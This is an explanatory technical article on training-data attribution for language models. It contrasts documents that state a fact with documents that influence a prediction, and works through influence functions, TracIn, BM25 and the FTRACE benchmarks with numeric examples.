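# Influential training documents versus documents that state a fact

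## Stating a fact and changing a prediction are different properties

Training-data attribution is the study of which training documents account for what a language model outputs. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Its developers set its internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on a very large collection of documents. An attribution method scores each training document for its contribution to one output of the trained model. Researchers want these scores for debugging models, choosing training data, and crediting or paying the text's owners.

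If a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", the top of an attribution ranking will often include documents that don't give her birthplace and only share the prompt's wording, describe a similar kind of person or contain the word "Warsaw". This is surprising partly because calling a document "responsible" for an output can mean two different things. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that two research fields use "attribution" in different senses. In work on citations it means that a source supports the output, while in work on training data it means that the model would have behaved differently without the source.

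### A fact, a query and four documents

Datasets of facts usually store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Carleton College, country, USA), an example from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). To test a language model on a triple, researchers write a template for the relation, fill in the subject, and leave the model to supply the object. For (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), the template "X was born in Y" gives the prompt "Marie Curie was born in". In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark with three templates per relation, so that "X's place of birth is Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y" test the same fact.

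A query consists of a prompt, such as "Marie Curie was born in", and an answer, such as "Warsaw". It must include the answer because an attribution score is about the probability of that particular answer. The answer can be false, so one can also ask which documents made "Paris" more likely.

Suppose the training corpus contains these four invented documents, among millions of others:

- The Curie sentence: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw."
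- The paraphrase: "The future Madame Curie came into the world in the Polish capital."
- The Einstein sentence: "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm."
- The snow report: "Heavy snow closed the airport in Warsaw."

The Curie sentence states the fact, while the paraphrase implies it without using "born" or "Warsaw". The Einstein sentence has the right wording but is about the wrong person. The snow report shares only the city and a preposition with the query.

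### What counts as support

The usual test for support is textual entailment, which Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set out in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Under their definition, one text entails another if people would typically infer the meaning of the second from the first. This is looser than logical proof because it allows ordinary background knowledge and accepts inferences that are very probable but not certain. In one of their examples, a text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The annotators accepted that it entails "the cardinal died in 1993", although he could in theory have been wounded then and died the following year.

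By this test, the Curie sentence supports the query, and so does the paraphrase if the reader knows that Warsaw is the Polish capital and that Madame Curie is Marie. The Einstein sentence and the snow report do not. Labelled datasets can be stricter than the definition. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) give the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a model could learn from "Obama was born in Hawaii" or infer from "Obama was born in Honolulu". Their labels come from an existing collection of annotated Wikipedia sentences and mostly cover literal statements like the first, so the Curie paraphrase might go unlabelled.

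This test does not refer to any model. Under Worledge and colleagues' formal definitions, an output has the same corroborating sources whichever model produces it, and a source can corroborate an output without having been in the training data. For tracing facts, a supporting document is a training document that passes the test.

### What counts as influence

Influence is a matter of cause and effect. Train a model on the whole corpus, train another on the corpus minus one document, and compare what the two models predict. This is leave-one-out influence. The usual yardstick is the loss on the query, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so a low loss means a confident model:

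$$\text{influence}(z, q) = L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta)$$

Here $z$ is the document, $q$ the query, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the parameters after training on everything, and $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training on everything except $z$. If the full model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60 and the model trained without the document gives it 0.50, the losses are about 0.51 and 0.69, and the influence is 0.18. The influence is positive when the document raises the probability of the answer and negative when it lowers it.

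In this example, the model's favoured answer may well be "Warsaw" both times. Worledge and colleagues point out that a document can change the loss without changing the meaning of the model's output. They propose a second measure that counts a source as contributing only if removing it changes the content of the answer. Almost all the work on training data uses the loss instead.

The definition is clear, but nobody can apply it to a whole corpus. Chang and colleagues trained their models on a collection of 365 million passages, so leave-one-out would take 365 million retrainings. Even if each took only an hour, far too little for a model with 8 billion parameters, running them one after another would take more than 41,000 years. The results would also be noisy. The starting parameters and the order of the documents are random, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models,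 and the effect of one passage can easily be smaller than that difference. Sindlinger and colleagues give this sensitivity to chance as one reason to doubt leave-one-out as a target, even where one could compute it.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that when a training set contains copies or near copies of an example, deleting one of them is likely to have no effect, even though the copies together matter a great deal. Many web pages state Curie's birthplace, so each page alone may have an influence close to zero.

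### Estimating influence from gradients

Because retraining is impractical, attribution methods estimate its effect from an existing model. Most use gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter were changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a tool from statistics to this problem. Start by giving document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, and ask how the best parameters would move. At the best parameters the gradient of the total loss is zero, and it must still be zero after the reweighting. Differentiating that condition gives the movement of the parameters per unit of extra weight, $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$. Multiplying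 by the query's gradient turns a movement of parameters into a change in the query's loss. Removing the document altogether amounts to a weight change of $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training documents. This cancels the minus sign and leaves a factor $1/n$, which is the same for every document and has no bearing on their order. What remains is the influence function:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

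The score is the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document's gradient. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means "gradient with respect to the parameters", and $\top$ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describe how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. With this sign convention, which Sindlinger and colleagues also use, a positive score means that removing the document is predicted to raise the loss on the answer. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they reported the effect of adding weight to a document. Helpful documents have negative scores in their version, so a reader who moves between papers has to check which convention each one uses.

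The inverse Hessian can completely reorder the documents. For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters and the query gradient is (2, 1). If one document has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 1), their dot products with the query gradient are 4 and 1. But if the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter, the inverse Hessian divides that parameter's contribution by ten. The scores become 0.4 and 1, so the second document now ranks first. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. When changing a parameter would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, adding or removing one document changes that parameter little.

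On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the changes in loss that Koh and Liang predicted closely matched those they measured after removing training images and retraining. Large language models are harder, partly because the derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Size is also a problem. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, so every method that works at this scale either approximates it or does without it.

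TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, does without. Its starting point is a different question: how much did the loss on the query drop at the moments when training used this document? One training step on $z$ moves the parameters by the step size $\eta$ times the gradient, in the downhill direction. For a small step, the resulting drop in the query's loss is approximately $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every step that used the document would give its total contribution, but would mean replaying the whole training run. So in practice one adds it up over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

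$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_i \eta_i \, \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that stage. The sign convention is the convenient one again, with positive scores for documents that lowered the loss. Garima and colleagues call these proponents. Later papers mostly use the word for whatever a method ranks near the top, and benchmarks speak of "ground-truth proponents" when they mean labelled supporting documents, which invites exactly the confusion between support and influence.

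TracIn and leave-one-out can disagree even when both calculations are exact. With a hundred copies of the Curie sentence in the corpus, leave-one-out may give each copy almost nothing, because ninety-nine others remain. TracIn divides the credit among them, and the copies that training used early, while the model was still unsure of the answer, earn most of it. (The checkpoint formula loses that last detail: identical texts have identical gradients, so it scores all the copies alike.)

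### A word-matching baseline and two ways to score a ranking

To find out whether these methods locate supporting documents, researchers compare them with an ordinary search engine formula, BM25, which involves no language model at all. It adds up a contribution from each query word that also occurs in the document:

$$\text{BM25}(z, q) = \sum_{t \in q} \log\frac{N+1}{N_t} \times \frac{(k_1+1)\, f}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar{\ell}\right) + f}$$

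The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In it, $N$ is the number of documents and $N_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$. In the fraction, $f$ is how often the word occurs in this document, $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length. Each repetition of a word raises the score by less than the one before, and longer documents score lower for the same number of occurrences. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set the strength of those two effects.

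Suppose that in a corpus of a million documents, 100 contain "Curie", 1,000 contain "Warsaw", 2,000 contain "Marie", 50,000 contain "born", 500,000 contain "was" and 900,000 contain "in". If each matching word occurs once and every document is of average length, the fraction equals 1 and only the logarithms matter. For the full query, including the answer, the Curie sentence scores 26.1, the paraphrase 9.3, the snow report 7.0 and the Einstein sentence 3.8. The two supporting documents score highest, and the shared phrase "was born in" adds little to the Einstein sentence's score because those words are common. But BM25 doesn't measure meaning either. "Marie Curie visited Warsaw" would score 22.3, far above the paraphrase, although it supports no claim about her birth.

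Two measures then summarise how well a ranking finds supporting documents. One is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first supporting document, averaged over all queries. If the first supporting documents for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 20, the reciprocals are 1, 0.25 and 0.05, and the MRR is 1.30 / 3 = 0.433. A perfect score is 1. Documents ranked after the first supporting one do not affect the score, and changes at the top of the ranking affect it most. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's reciprocal by 0.5, while a fall from rank 4 to rank 20 lowers it by only 0.2.

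Recall@k is computed from the first $k$ documents, often ten, and its definition varies. Chang and colleagues count the share of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten. If the first supporting documents for three facts are at ranks 1, 4 and 20, the score is two out of three. The common definition in search research is the share of all supporting documents that appear in the top $k$. The two definitions can give very different scores. If a fact has 40 supporting documents and ten of them fill the top ten, the fact counts as a full success under the first definition but scores 0.25 under the second.

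### The two questions put to the four documents

A document supports the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw if it states or entails it. It influences the model's prediction if training the model without it would change the probability the model gives to "Warsaw". MRR and Recall@k measure how well a ranking retrieves supporting documents, while an influence function estimates the effect of removing a document from training.

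The Curie sentence supports the fact whatever the model has learned, but its influence depends on the rest of the corpus. Removing it could make the model lose the answer if the birthplace appears nowhere else, and may have no measurable effect if thousands of other pages state it too. The paraphrase also supports the fact. It doesn't contain "Warsaw", so training on it directly raises the probability of "the Polish capital" after a mention of Madame Curie. Whether it also raises the probability of "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" depends on how far the model connects the two phrasings.

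The Einstein sentence entails nothing about Curie. It can still affect the prediction, because "Marie Curie was born in" could also continue with "1867", and sentences of this form make a place name more likely in that position. They also make "Ulm" more likely, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the probability of "Warsaw". The snow report makes "Warsaw" a little more likely in general, and more so after "in". In a corpus that rarely mentions the city, that could affect the answer more than another copy of the Curie sentence would in a corpus full of Curie biographies.

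## The first benchmark for tracing facts (2022)

Before 2022, researchers had mostly tested attribution methods on classifiers, where they judged the methods by how well their scores exposed mislabelled training data. Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative test of whether the same methods can trace a fact in a language model to its source. If a model cannot complete a fact after its long initial training (pretraining), but can after a much shorter round of further training (fine-tuning) on sentences that state it, then it presumably learned the fact from those sentences. An attribution method should therefore rank them near the top. The researchers called this setup "novel fact injection".

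### Wikipedia sentences with a gap

The sentences in the main dataset, FTRACE-TREX, come from TREx, an existing collection of Wikipedia introductions annotated with the facts that each sentence expresses. For example, a sentence about Mishal Husain taking over as word pronouncer on the BBC series *Star Spell* is annotated with the fact that Husain works for the BBC. Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples from each pairing of a sentence and a fact, one with the subject blanked out and one with the object blanked out. In this case, the model had to supply "Mishal Husain" in one and "BBC" in the other. This process produced 1,560,453 examples.

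The 31,479 queries come from LAMA, a set of template sentences about the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for" with the answer "BBC". A query has 83 supporting examples on average, but some of these are the same sentence with different gaps. The researchers therefore ranked sentences, giving each one the highest score among its gapped versions. The queries have only 2,266 distinct answers, so each answer is shared by about 14 queries on average. A method that looks only for the answer word will therefore find many sentences about other people and things.

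The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model from Google with 580 million parameters. Its pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, and so probably most of these facts. Even so, the right answer was among its three most likely completions for only 24.3% of the queries. Fine-tuning on the TREx examples raised its accuracy to 47.4%. For the main test, Akyürek and colleagues kept only queries whose answer was outside the top three before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. Their scores are averages over three random samples of 200 such queries.

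### Why each query had only a few hundred candidates

Computing the gradients for a few hundred examples took about 15 minutes per query. At that rate, scoring all 1.56 million would have taken more than a month for each one. Compressing the gradients would have made the job cheaper, but then nobody could have told whether a poor result came from the method or from the compression. The researchers instead scored a small candidate set for each query, made up of:

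- all the labelled supporting examples;
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query;
- 100 random examples of any kind.

The researchers included the BM25 hits to make the test hard, since these share many words with the query. They added the same-answer examples because they had noticed that attribution methods tended to retrieve them. *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows some of these retrievals. For the query "Karel van Mander I used to communicate in", with the answer "Dutch", TracIn's top three sentences were about Hungarian refugees in Dutch homes, the Dutch name of a church, and a writer from Suriname who worked in Dutch. None mentions van Mander, and the missing word in all three is "Dutch".

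Leaving out most of the corpus makes the test easier for the gradient methods. If TracIn ranks a supporting sentence second among the candidates for a query, dozens of unrelated sentences in the full corpus might score higher and push it down to rank 50. Every supporting sentence is already among the candidates, so the MRR on the candidate set is an upper bound on the MRR over the full corpus. Leaving out the other sentences doesn't raise BM25's score, because its top 100 are all in the candidate set and keep their order. A method that scores below BM25 on the candidates would therefore also score below it on the full corpus, but a method that scores above BM25 on the candidates might still score below it on the full corpus.

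### BM25 against the model-based scores

Akyürek and colleagues gave TracIn several advantages. They replaced its dot product with a cosine, which is unit normalisation applied to both gradients:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\sum_i \frac{g_i(q)\cdot g_i(z)}{\lVert g_i(q)\rVert\,\lVert g_i(z)\rVert}$$

Here $g_i(z)$ is the gradient on example $z$ at checkpoint $i$, and the sum runs over three checkpoints. They also rescaled the gradients as Adafactor, the algorithm that trained the model, does before each update. They tried many combinations of the model's layers and reported the best. They ran BM25 with its default settings.

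These choices had large effects with checkpoints from pretraining. Dropping unit normalisation lowered the MRR by 33 points out of 100, and dropping the Adafactor rescaling lowered it by 7. Including each answer's end marker in the loss lowered it by 25, although the marker carries no information about any fact. With checkpoints from fine-tuning, the effects were smaller and mostly within the noise.

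The researchers also tested an embedding method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts and uses no gradients. It worked best with the output of the model's first layer, where each word still has much the same representation whatever the sentence. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that much of its success came from matching similar words. As a check on all the methods, they added a baseline that gives a score of 1 to every example with the right answer and 0 to the rest. The results, with MRR and Recall@10 as percentages, were:

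| Method | Checkpoints | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching baseline | none | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| BM25 | none | 77.6 | 60.9 |
| TracIn | fine-tuning | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| TracIn | pretraining | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Embedding | fine-tuning | 64.3 | 57.9 |
| Embedding | pretraining | 60.6 | 54.9 |
| TracIn + embedding | fine-tuning | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| TracIn + embedding | pretraining | 67.7 | 61.6 |

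BM25 has the highest MRR by ten points. Since an MRR can't be lower than the share of queries with a supporting sentence in first place, TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints ranked a non-supporting sentence first for more than half of the queries. By a similar calculation, BM25 ranked a supporting sentence first for at least 55% of them.

The methods are much closer on Recall@10, where the two combinations are slightly ahead of BM25, though by less than the variation between samples. Recall@10 must here mean the share of all supporting sentences that reach the top ten. If it meant the share of queries with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten, BM25 could not have an MRR of 77.6 with a recall of 60.9. So the model-based methods got almost as many of the supporting sentences into the top ten as BM25 did, but they more often ranked other sentences above them.

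The paper's appendix shows where the methods went wrong by giving separate MRRs for the first sentence with the right answer, the first with the right relation and the first with the right subject. TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints scored 99.5, 88.7 and 49.2. (The published headings seem to be in the wrong order, since the answer-matching baseline scores 98 under "subject". The earlier version of the paper has that score under "object", which fits.) TracIn's subject score is close to its 48.6 for the whole fact, so the first sentence it ranked about the right person or thing nearly always stated the fact. But it often ranked sentences about someone else higher, which for the Curie query would mean other people born in Warsaw. BM25 scored 88.3, 85.7 and 79.3, so it beat TracIn only at finding the subject. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, such as names.

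Later work suggests the bounds were generous. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 FTRACE-TREX queries on a fixed pool of 10,000 examples. BM25 reached an F1 of 0.40 and TracIn 0.02. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the supporting examples and little else. The measure and the fine-tuned model differed from those used in 2022, so the larger pool can't explain all of the drop in scores. Chang and colleagues later searched an entire pretraining corpus instead of candidate sets.

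### Invented facts in varied wording

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that real facts put the model-based methods at a disadvantage, so they built a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. Its 5,000 entities are numbers, each with four spellings. Entity 4, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". The 37 relations come from the real dataset, and nearly all have two phrasings. Each training example states two random facts, with gaps for the model to fill.

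For example, one query is "entity-3300 was written in", with the answer "entity-CMXCVII". A supporting example contains the words "CMXCVII-entity is the writing place of entity-MMMCCC". This is the same fact, because MMMCCC is 3300 in Roman numerals, but the two texts share no word that BM25 could match. BM25 can still find some supporting examples, because a query has 62 of them on average and some will happen to use the same spellings as the query.

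The pretrained model answered none of these queries correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered 81% correctly. On the queries the fine-tuned model had learned, TracIn always ranked a supporting example first, for an MRR of 100, and 99.5% of its top ten results were supporting examples. The embedding method was almost as good, with an MRR of 99.6. BM25 had an MRR of 87.7, and only about half of its top ten results stated the fact. The answer-matching baseline had an MRR of 36.5.

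### Explanations for the gap in 2022

Akyürek and colleagues offered three explanations for the poor results on real facts. The first was saturation. The gradient on a text shrinks once the model predicts it with confidence, so if mT5 had partly learned a fact in pretraining, fine-tuning would leave little for TracIn to detect. The second was lexical overlap. Wikipedia and the LAMA templates mostly use the same names for the same things, which helps a method that counts shared words. In the earlier version of the paper, they reported an average of 1.32 spellings per subject or object, compared with four in the synthetic data. The third was that influence could be spread over many sentences. The model had trained on similar sentences throughout pretraining, so each candidate might have contributed very little.

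The evidence for saturation was mixed. In its favour, TracIn did better with pretraining checkpoints (an MRR of 62.4) than with fine-tuning checkpoints (48.6), where the model was more confident. This was surprising, because the queries were about facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. But the appendix also covers facts the model had learned before fine-tuning began. If saturation were the cause, fine-tuning checkpoints should do worst on those facts. Instead they scored 64.2, against 54.5 for pretraining checkpoints. Akyürek and colleagues warned against comparing the two groups of facts directly, because the pretraining facts had 2.5 times as many supporting examples. That could have made them easier to trace, although BM25 scored 77.6 on both groups.

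Lexical overlap alone can't explain the reversal on the synthetic data either. If the varied wording had been decisive, BM25's score should have fallen, but it rose by ten points, while TracIn's rose from 48.6 to 100. The synthetic task was easier for every method, including the answer-matching baseline, whose score more than doubled. One likely reason is that the synthetic examples contain only two facts in a fixed grammar, while a Wikipedia sentence contains much else that affects its gradient.

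The contrast between the datasets shows that gradient scores can find supporting examples. With new facts, short texts and only a few hundred candidates, TracIn found them almost perfectly, even when the wording differed. The contrast doesn't show which difference between the datasets was responsible, because FTRACE-SYNTH changed the novelty of the facts, the wording and the kind of text together. It also doesn't show that TracIn would beat BM25 on all 3.19 million synthetic examples, because TracIn's score of 100 is only an upper bound.

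In 2022, BM25's lead over TracIn on real text looked like a fault in the attribution methods. Akyürek and colleagues did not consider BM25 ideal, and they took its lead as a sign of how much the other methods could improve. They concluded that the methods needed a great deal of work before anyone could rely on them to trace facts.

This conclusion assumes that the labelled sentences are the ones that taught the model the fact. Some of the labels are wrong. One sentence describes Hessel Miedema as a leading Dutch art historian and an authority on Karel van Mander, but it is labelled as stating that van Mander communicated in Dutch. The researchers also considered whether TracIn's apparent errors might be sentences from which the model could have inferred the fact. In the earlier version of the paper, they reported that most were not, and that many had the right relation but the wrong subject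 and object. They judged this by reading the sentences, which can show whether a sentence supports a fact but not whether it changed the prediction. Fine-tuning could also have improved the answers in more general ways, for example by teaching the model what kind of answer each template calls for. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues removed every labelled supporting example for 50 of the facts and retrained a smaller mT5 model. Its accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points.

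## Why shared wording and shared answers raise a gradient score

On the 2022 benchmark, the sentence that TracIn ranked first almost always contained the right answer, but it was often about the wrong person or thing. The way gradients are calculated makes this likely. The reason is easiest to see in the last layer of a language model, for one predicted word at a time.

### The gradient for one predicted token

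A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The output layer is a table of weights, $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden vector gives that token's logit, $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$.

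If the correct token is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative with respect to a logit is $p_i$ for every wrong token and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. As a vector, this is

$$\delta = p - e_y$$

where the one-hot vector $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the correct token and 0 everywhere else. This difference is the prediction error. It is negative for the correct token, whose logit training will raise, and positive for all the others, whose logits training will lower.

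Each weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through the logit $z_i$, so its entry in the gradient is $\delta_i h_j$. To compare a query $q$ with a token in a document $d$, a gradient method multiplies the matching entries of two such tables and adds up the products:

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(\delta^q_i h^q_j\right)\left(\delta^d_i h^d_j\right) = \left(\delta^q\cdot\delta^d\right)\left(h^q\cdot h^d\right)$$

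The score is therefore how well the errors match multiplied by how well the contexts match. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) show in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that the scores of influence functions, TracIn and a third method split similarly into terms for the errors on the two texts and a term for how similar the model's representations of them are.

The context match is high when the model has condensed the two preceding texts into similar vectors. The output layer makes each prediction from one such vector alone, so contexts followed by the same kind of text tend to have similar vectors. For example, the vector for "Albert Einstein was born in" can resemble the one for "Marie Curie was born in".

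When the two texts have the same answer, the error match is positive whatever the model predicts. Both errors are negative for the answer and positive for every other token, so every product in the sum is positive. This helps explain why the answer word affects the rankings so strongly.

When the answers differ, the sign of the error match depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose that after "was born in" it gives a probability of 0.1 to "Warsaw", 0.1 to "Ulm" and 0.8 to "a" (as in "a small village"), whoever the sentence is about. The errors are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) for the Curie query and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8) for the Einstein sentence, and the error match is 0.46. It is positive because training on either text would shift probability from "a" to the two cities. Now suppose the model has learned to predict a city, and gives 0.45 to each city and 0.1 to "a". The error match becomes −0.485,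 and training on the Einstein sentence would now increase the loss on the Curie query. So training on a sentence that shares only the template can lower the query's loss early in training but raise it later.

Neither the error match nor the context match depends on whether the document asserts the fact. "It is a myth that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" denies the fact, but it could score very high because the right answer follows almost the right words. A paraphrase that ends in "the Polish capital" states the fact, but "Warsaw" is never the correct next token in it. At the output layer, training on this paraphrase slightly lowers the logit of "Warsaw" wherever the contexts match.

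### An example with three cities

Suppose a model can give only three answers: Paris, Rome and Oslo. The query about an invented sculptor is "Lena Vogt was born in", and the correct answer is "Paris". The model gives Paris a probability of 0.2, Rome 0.5 and Oslo 0.3, so the query's error is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Every hidden vector has length 1, so a context match can't exceed 1.

Document A supports the fact with the words "The sculptor Lena Vogt, a native of Paris". The model already gives Paris a probability of 0.9, so the error is (−0.1, 0.06, 0.04). The context match with the query is 0.6.

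Document B, "Tomas Reyl was born in Paris", gives another person's birthplace. The model assigns Paris a probability of only 0.3. The error is (−0.7, 0.4, 0.3), and the context match is 0.5.

The scores are:

- for A, (0.08 + 0.03 + 0.012) × 0.6 = 0.122 × 0.6 = 0.073;
- for B, (0.56 + 0.20 + 0.09) × 0.5 = 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.

B scores almost six times as high as A entirely because of the error match, although A is about the right person and has the closer context.

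The result would change if A used the query's exact words. A model makes the same prediction when given the same tokens, so a document that began "Lena Vogt was born in Paris" would have the same error as the query and a context match of 1, for a score of 0.98. Supporting documents rank lower when the model has learned their wording of the fact but not yet the query's.

Yu and colleagues built documents like B on purpose. They taught a model invented functions that always return the same value, then asked it to complete sentences such as "The output of f(67) is". In one version of the test, half of the training documents were single lines in the same form that ended in the right value but were about a different function. Adding these lines made the best gradient methods worse at finding the documents that described the right function.

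### Saturation

Document A scores low because of saturation. Yu and colleagues prove that the length of the error vector always lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. At a probability of 0.3, the length is at least 0.7. At 0.9 it is at most 0.14, and at 0.99 at most 0.014, so a document that the model has learned thoroughly gets almost no score. (A different loss function, the negative log-odds, removes the factor $1-p$.)

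Saturation of the query matters less for the ranking. At any one checkpoint, the length of the query's error multiplies every document's score by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. It can still affect the ranking when scores are summed over several checkpoints, because checkpoints where the model was already sure of the answer add little to any document's total.

A score from the end of training can therefore miss a document that affected the model earlier. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the model had the same error, (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), on the query and on both documents, with the same context matches as before. A would score 0.588 and B 0.490. TracIn can detect this earlier influence only if one of its checkpoints comes from that stage of training.

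There is some evidence of saturation in a large model. Chang and colleagues searched for sentences that support the true answer, both for facts that their 8-billion-parameter model got right and for facts that it got wrong. With an uncorrected gradient dot product, the MRR was 0.055 for the facts it got right and 0.086 for those it got wrong. BM25 scored 0.591 and 0.593, so the facts the model got wrong were not simply easier to trace. Saturation would explain the difference if the model also predicts sentences more confidently when they are about facts it knows. But both gradient scores are very low, and saturation can't account for most of the gap between them and BM25's.

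### Large gradients and relative influence

A document with a very large gradient can rank first for queries it has little to do with. Outliers and mislabelled examples often have large gradients because the model predicts them badly. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits and used influence functions to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images ranked first, so some were chosen for several test images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of just 0.17.

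Their solution was to change the question. They asked which training example could change the loss on the query most if the model as a whole could change only by a fixed amount. Changing the weight of document $z$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by a distance of $|\epsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert$ and changes the query's loss by $|\epsilon\, I(z,q)|$. If the parameters may move no further than a distance $r$, then $|\epsilon|$ can be at most $r/\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert$, and the largest possible change in the query's loss is

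$$r\,\frac{|I(z,q)|}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert}$$

The limit $r$ is the same for every document and has no effect on the ranking. What remains is the influence divided by the distance that the document moves the parameters. Without a Hessian, this means dividing by the length of the document's gradient, which is unit normalisation. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient as well turns the score into a cosine, but does not change the order. (Barshan and colleagues also derived a version that limits the change in the model's losses, and divides by the square root of the document's influence on itself. With a Hessian correction, unit normalisation is equivalent to that version.)

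With relative influence, 8,582 different images ranked first for the 10,000 test images, and the average probability of their correct labels was 0.93. In a separate test with 100 images, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training image for each and retrained. The loss on the test image changed by an average of 0.0106 with ordinary influence and 0.0084 with relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. But removing the image ranked first by ordinary influence moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the one ranked first by relative influence.

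Unit normalisation also reverses the order in the three-city example. The error vectors have lengths of 0.990 for the query, 0.123 for A and 0.860 for B. Dividing by these lengths raises A's score to 0.60 and B's to 0.50, so A, the supporting document, now ranks first. The error match is now almost exactly 1 for both documents, so only the context match separates them.

A ranks first because it does more for the query per unit of change in the model, which does not mean that it contributes more than B at this checkpoint. A's gradient is so short that the limit on the model's change allows about seven times as much extra weight for A as for B. This measure is arguably a better sign of relevance, but it no longer estimates what removing the document would do.

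The correction is still very useful for tracing facts, as it was on the 2022 benchmark. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266 in a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and from 0.003 to 0.252 in their full pretraining corpus. Without unit normalisation, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients.

Unit normalisation also found documents with more real effect on the model, which is surprising because it penalises documents with large effects. Chang and colleagues took one further training step on each of the top ten Wikipedia sentences separately and measured the change in the answer's probability. The average gain was 0.35 percentage points without unit normalisation and 0.65 with it. They concluded that the correction removes noise. Some documents with large gradients had a high estimated influence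 on the query but little actual effect on it.

Removing the outliers still doesn't guarantee that the remaining documents support the answer. In another test, Barshan and colleagues trained a model to predict the language of a surname from its spelling. For "Vasyukov", which is Russian, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and "Tzarakov". These are good explanations because the ending "-kov" is the evidence for the answer. But if the query were about a person's birthplace, favouring close matches could just as well return a sentence with the same wording about someone else.

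### Dilution across a document

So far each document has consisted of a single predicted token. A real document has hundreds, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with the fact.

Add some unrelated text to both documents in the example. Suppose that it contributes a gradient of length 1 to A and 0.5 to B, at right angles to the gradients of the query and of the answer tokens. The dot products with the query stay the same. But the gradient of A now has a length of $\sqrt{0.123^2 + 1^2} = 1.008$, eight times as long as before, while that of B has grown only from 0.860 to $\sqrt{0.860^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.995$. Unit normalisation now divides A's small dot product by a length that comes almost entirely from irrelevant text, and B is far ahead again:

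| Score | A, which states the fact | B, about another person |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, answer token only | 0.073 | 0.425 |
| Unit normalisation, answer token only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Unit normalisation, whole document | 0.07 | 0.43 |

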